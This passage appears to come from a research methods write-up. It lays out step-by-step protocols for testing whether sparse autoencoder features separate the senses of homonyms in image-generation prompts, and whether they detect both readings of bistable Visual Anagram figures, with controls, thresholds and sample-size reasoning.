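2. For each test word, write six pairs of prompts for the same object and six for different objects. Add context that fixes the sense, and vary the scene equally in both kinds of pair. This gives 1,680 pairs. If results for the same word have a correlation of 0.1, they are worth $1680/2.1 = 800$ independent ones.
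3. Generate the images with SDXL Turbo in a single step, which avoids having to choose a step. Check that each image shows the intended object, replace those that don't, and report how many failed.
4. Find the object with a segmentation model and average every feature over the locations it covers. Choose the block and the overlap threshold using only the 31 words set aside.
5. Report all four counts and the accuracy, both for the top feature and for the overlap of the ten strongest. To get a confidence interval, resample whole words, not single pairs.
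6. Run the untrained SAE, the neurons and the cosine similarity of the activations on the same pairs. Then repeat the test with unambiguous descriptions in place of the homonyms.
7. Do all this for at least three SAEs trained with different seeds, and report each result.
8. Give the top features from the correct different-object pairs an intruder test, with images from unrelated prompts.

I expect step 6 to be the hardest to pass, because it requires the trained SAE to beat the untrained one in every run. The difference between the results for homonyms and descriptions then shows how much the ambiguous word itself matters.

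### A protocol for images

A same/different table doesn't suit bistable images, so this protocol counts the figures that activate the features for both readings.

1. Choose ten animals and make 20 Visual Anagrams, each from a different pair of them. Have people confirm that they can see both animals and mark the lines that both readings use.
2. Make 150 ordinary drawings of each animal in the same style. Use 50 to choose features and 100 to set thresholds.
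3. Average each feature over the patches that cover the head, leaving out the class token. Repeat the measurement on the marked lines alone, with new thresholds for regions of that size.
4. For each animal, choose the features with the highest AUROC against the other nine, using average ranks for ties. Set the threshold for each reading at the level that only five of the 100 drawings of the competing animal exceed.
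5. Count the figures in which both readings exceed their thresholds. If the figures behaved like ordinary drawings, about 5% would pass, and four or more out of 20 would do so only 1.6% of the time. If the true rate were 30%, at least four would pass 89% of the time.
6. Check the thresholds on drawings of both animals side by side, which should pass, and on drawings of a third animal, which should activate neither set.
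7. Repeat the count with random sets of features that fire equally often on drawings, and with a linear classifier on CLIP's own activations.
8. Train at least three SAEs and choose the features again in each. Then look for second meanings with an intruder test on ordinary photographs.

Twenty figures can be enough here, whereas the prompts need hundreds of pairs, because the pass rate to beat is 5% for the figures and 50% for the prompts. The figures are not fully independent, since each animal appears in four of them on average. Using 40 animals would fix that but take 6,000 drawings instead of 1,500.
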